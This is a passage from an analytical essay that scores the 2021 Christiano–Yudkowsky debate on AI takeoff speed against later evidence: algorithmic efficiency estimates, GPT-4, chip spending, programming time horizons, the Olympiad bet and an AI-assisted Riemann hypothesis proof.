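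About half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, seems to come from the training and half from letting the model think for longer when somebody uses it. The training would then account for a factor of only about three, although the longer thinking would be much less useful without it. This split depends on the assumption that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially its predecessor with reasoning training added. The benefits were also uneven, with about a tenth of the benchmarks showing essentially no improvement.

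Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2, and occasionally about 10, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. But a 2026 experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models using combinations of published designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. All six years of changes to the models were together worth a factor of 3.7, while better data was worth a factor of 12. The largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the experiment could easily miss gains that appear at larger sizes.

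A fourfold limit now looks too low for the largest training runs, though Christiano seems to have been right about the direction. No measured advance since 2021 comes close to the hundredfold gain he read in the transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain from one idea equals about one year of budget growth, and a tenfold gain equals about 20 months.

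### How far to trust the numbers

These figures are extrapolated a very long way from small experiments. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budgets were several orders of magnitude larger than any they used. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to pass through a measured point. The two big changes account for most of the gain in either case, so that finding is more robust than the total.

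Estimates from real models are no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. It uses families of models built with the same methods to estimate how much capability rises with compute, and attributes the rest of the yearly improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the range runs from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to 50. Much of that spread comes from the choice of family. Using Meta's Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4 a year, and using its Llama 3.1 models gives 20.

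Their method also assumes that an algorithm saves the same share of compute at every size, because they had too little data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the assumption fails for the transformer. The two papers therefore measure somewhat different things, so neither can confirm the other.

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began rising faster in about April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. They connect the acceleration with reasoning models, though its estimated start is some months before o1. An idea worth ten times the compute seems to have sped up progress without producing an obvious jump. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the 2024 acceleration is itself uncertain.

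### When ideas and spending multiply each other

The previous section's formula for effective compute has separate factors for spending and algorithmic efficiency, but the two are linked if an idea becomes more valuable as budgets grow. Suppose a developer adopts the transformer, then spends ten times as much and discovers nothing else. Its effective compute rises about 24-fold when measured against an LSTM, and the extra factor of 2.4 is counted as algorithmic progress. If the baseline is the transformer it already had, the rise is tenfold and comes entirely from spending. There is no single answer to whether progress is 60% algorithms and 40% parameters, because the shares depend on which architecture is the baseline.

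The size of a jump also depends on when somebody finds the idea. If they find it while budgets are small, part of its value arrives later, as spending rises, and progress looks smooth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an idea that would give a factor of 3 if found today but gives a factor of 100 because nobody finds it until budgets are much larger. A jump of the sort Yudkowsky expected could happen this way in a rich industry.

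Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that such an idea would stay hidden. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100, rather than the 1,000 a good one would reach, and people would notice. Large budgets make good ideas easier to recognise, which favours Christiano and Shulman. A method that does worse than its rivals in small trials but better in large ones would be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and researchers who test ideas at small scale first could discard such a method.

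This also matters for the period when AI begins to do AI research. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought compares an algorithmic gain of 21,400 times between 2017 and 2025 with one of 155 times if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. If past algorithmic progress depended this much on bigger budgets, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might make slower progress than the old trend suggests. But Forethought allows that larger runs may lead to ideas unlike any found so far, in which case the past is a poor guide to whether future progress will be faster or slower.

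*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes the small gains since the transformer as support for the view that people quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows, which it loosely associates with Christiano. Its author also expects language models to be replaced by a different approach that needs very little compute to train. If researchers get close to the limits of that approach just as quickly, takeoff would be sudden, an argument neither side in 2021 would have found comfortable.

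## How the forecasts of 2021 turned out

Few of the 2021 predictions had dates, and several were only signs to watch for. The third column of the table shows which view each event would support if it happened.

| Forecast or sign | Who made it | Favours | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's impressions of GPT-4 improve along with its benchmarks | Shulman | Christiano | Happened |
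| Use of AI chips grows enormously, with net value to buyers | Shulman | Christiano, slightly | Growth happened; net value unsettled |
| A developer spends over $50 billion on one model | Yudkowsky | Christiano | No known case |
| Huge kinks in loss curves for programming or Putnam problems, from a local discovery | Shulman | Yudkowsky | Faster progress, but no kink of that kind |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | Yudkowsky | Happened |
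| AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | Christiano 4% | Yudkowsky | Did not happen |
| Automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis before sustained 7% world growth | Christiano 1/3 | Yudkowsky, modestly | Happened |
| The same proof before the end of the world | Yudkowsky 40% to 65% | Neither | Happened |

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next month that training had cost more than $100 million. Yudkowsky's figure of $120 million was therefore about right. Outside estimates put the training compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly 70 times GPT-3's. That is more than the 30-fold gain Yudkowsky had settled on, even without counting any better algorithms.

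OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test much like the one Shulman had proposed. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same method as GPT-4, fitted a curve to their losses and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training run began. The prediction was accurate, even though none of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to forecast. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

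People noticed the improvement too. OpenAI's evaluators preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70% of about 5,000 prompts. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would scale to.

Shulman was right about GPT-4, but the result is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky had said only that he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4 was disappointing, and he thought the trend was more likely to fail somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 (Shulman and Yudkowsky). OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and design secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from money and how much from new ideas.

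### Atari, translation and cars

One dispute ended within weeks. On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He wrote that, if the reports were true, it looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI (Christiano and Yudkowsky). DeepMind's earlier program MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, but it also played better. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the best version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well.

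Christiano guessed that earlier yearly improvements had been about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold improvement was not shocking. He also suspected that DeepMind had not tried hard on this measure. DeepMind then published similar results of its own, and Yudkowsky conceded a point. But Yudkowsky reasonably complained that if neglect explains away a big jump in Atari, AGI might also come from a neglected line of research.

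In the same log, Christiano's median forecast for 2024 was real-time translation by a big language model with extra training, about as good as a fairly strong bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, interpreting between English and Italian speakers. The demonstration fits his forecast well, although it did not measure the quality of the translation. He gave Tesla a one in three chance of full self-driving in 2024, and its cars still needed a supervising driver at the end of that year. If Tesla failed, he gave its rival Waymo a 10% chance of reaching about half of the big American cities, but Waymo was serving only a few. Yudkowsky offered no probabilities on these questions, so the results are better evidence about Christiano's judgement than about which view is right.

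### Chips and the cost of one model

Shulman's evidence for a boom in chips was the share price of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. It had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014, and he thought the price made sense only with "more crazy growth". Nvidia's revenue then rose from $27 billion in the financial year ending January 2022 to about $216 billion in the year ending January 2026. But Yudkowsky had also found such a boom fairly plausible, since companies could use huge numbers of chips at the fringes of the economy.

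It is harder to say whether buyers got net value. OpenAI, which depends on huge numbers of chips, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). On these figures, OpenAI is still spending in the hope of future gains, as Christiano said AI labs were doing in 2021. It may profit later, and its customers may get more from its products than they pay.

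Yudkowsky had said that spending above $50 billion on one model would start to feel a little like the Paulverse, and that $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence (Christiano and colleagues). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). But the data centres this borrowing helps fund train many models and serve customers for years, so it does not show that spending on any one model has passed $50 billion.

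Public figures for single models are much lower. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, and he expected runs of $10 billion or even $100 billion between 2025 and 2027. OpenAI's accounts suggest a rough upper limit on its training spending in 2026. Its revenue plus its loss implies costs of about $21 billion in the quarter, including staff, research, training and running its products. At that rate, a $50 billion model would have taken all of the company's spending for about seven months. OpenAI probably hasn't trained one, and no other developer has announced one.

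The direction of investment is better evidence for Christiano than the amount. Yudkowsky had compared investors to the owner of a stable of cheetahs, who would see no reason to copy humans, because humans outran cheetahs only once they could build cars (Christiano and Yudkowsky). He argued that money might similarly go to profitable robots while AGI grew out of something that looked useless. Christiano answered that whatever led to transformative AI would by then be receiving far more work than language models were in 2021. Language models have since attracted most of the new money, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 are built on them. If AGI comes from the same line of work, Christiano will have been right about where the investment would go.

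### Programming and Putnam problems

The Putnam is a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In 2024 Tsoukalas and colleagues introduced *PutnamBench*, a test built from 640 Putnam problems and requiring proofs that a computer can check. The systems they tried solved only a handful. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The improvement was clearly large, although the two results are not directly comparable because DeepSeek's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

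These are scores, though, and Shulman had written about loss. A score can rise sharply while the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete about 1% of proofs, but if it improves to 98% per step, it will complete 67%.

AI progress in programming has a longer record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR put the longest horizon at about an hour and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

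Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old rate. It took 20, so models were about 13 months ahead of the earlier trend. METR used new and harder tasks for the latest figures, so the comparison is approximate. Progress did speed up, but the gain was spread over many models and several companies. Shulman's sign required a discovery much bigger than the transformer, and reasoning training, the obvious candidate, has a smaller measured gain.

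The method seems to have mattered. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time and had no reasoning training. It solved 37% of the problems on a contest for American high-school students, against 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%. Making models larger still helped, but reasoning training helped much more on this sort of problem. This is roughly how Yudkowsky expected progress to go.

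Companies then spent more on the technique. OpenAI said that o1's successor, o3, took about ten times as much training compute. So the faster trend probably came from a new idea that gave companies a reason to spend more, and we can't separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the spending using the METR data.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company reported no significant speed-up from using AI in its research. This favours Shulman, but it is a company's account of one of its own models. But weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building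 its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

### The Olympiad bet

The closest thing to a formal bet was on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for high-school students. Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under human time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

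They scored the bet in bits. Yudkowsky had given gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log2(16/8) = 1 bit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log2(92/84), about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI's experimental model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). The programmer Simon Willison noted that both companies' systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth, which only six of the 630 human contestants solved completely. According to a comment on the original post, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

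He was right about the hardest problem, partly because of how he had defined it. He normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but chose problem 3 for any year when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. AlphaProof also took far longer than the contest allows.

The gold medals showed less new ability than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five problems the systems solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, so the systems were lucky in the problems they faced. Epoch AI did find their reliability impressive, since each had a single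 submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

Yudkowsky still deserves his bit, because Christiano had already raised his probability of gold to allow for an easy contest, which he said in the comments was fairly likely with four to choose from. Christiano had also said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, with a somewhat smaller change if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. But he thought the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend.

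### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check (Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The Lean community ran several independent checkers and certified the statement and the proof the next day (Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026)).

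Christiano gave a one in three chance that an "automated proof" would come before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year. World growth is still around 3%, so the proof came first. It would be a stretch to call it a human proof, since Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Somebody could still quibble about "automated", because he prompted the model patiently for a long time.

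Christiano had guessed that Yudkowsky would put more than 90% on a proof before AI-driven growth. Yudkowsky replied that any such confidence would come mostly from expecting the growth not to happen. He instead estimated the chance of a proof before the end of the world. He put it at 65% if the end was relatively far off and 40% if it was about five years away, because in a rush people might never get round to this particular problem (Christiano and colleagues).

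Yudkowsky never gave a number for Christiano's version, but a rough comparison is possible by reconstructing one. He doubted that 7% growth would come before the end, so he would expect a proof that came before the end to usually come before the growth too. His implied probability for Christiano's event is then a little below 40% to 65%. Dividing by one third gives odds of at most about two to one in his favour, or one bit, and perhaps hardly any advantage.

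On 24 September Christiano added that a proof would be "not that surprising". He did not know where formal mathematics stood among the useful things AI might do, and he thought 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first. Yudkowsky had worried that the problem might turn out to suit existing techniques even though they were still far from AGI. In 2026 he sounded much surer of its importance, calling it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His earlier caution is a reason not to give the result too much weight.

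The timing surprised forecasters, who a week earlier had still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, as Yudkowsky noted. Progress was extremely fast, but it had the cruder predecessors that Shulman expected. In August Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem (Howlett, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on open problems, including one on the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026).

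In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined a scenario in which a machine proof of the hypothesis persuaded Jeff Bezos to put $50 billion into a successor model, which then ended the world. He thought this was as plausible as any story in which economic growth attracted the investment. Investors had committed far more than $50 billion to AI before the proof existed.
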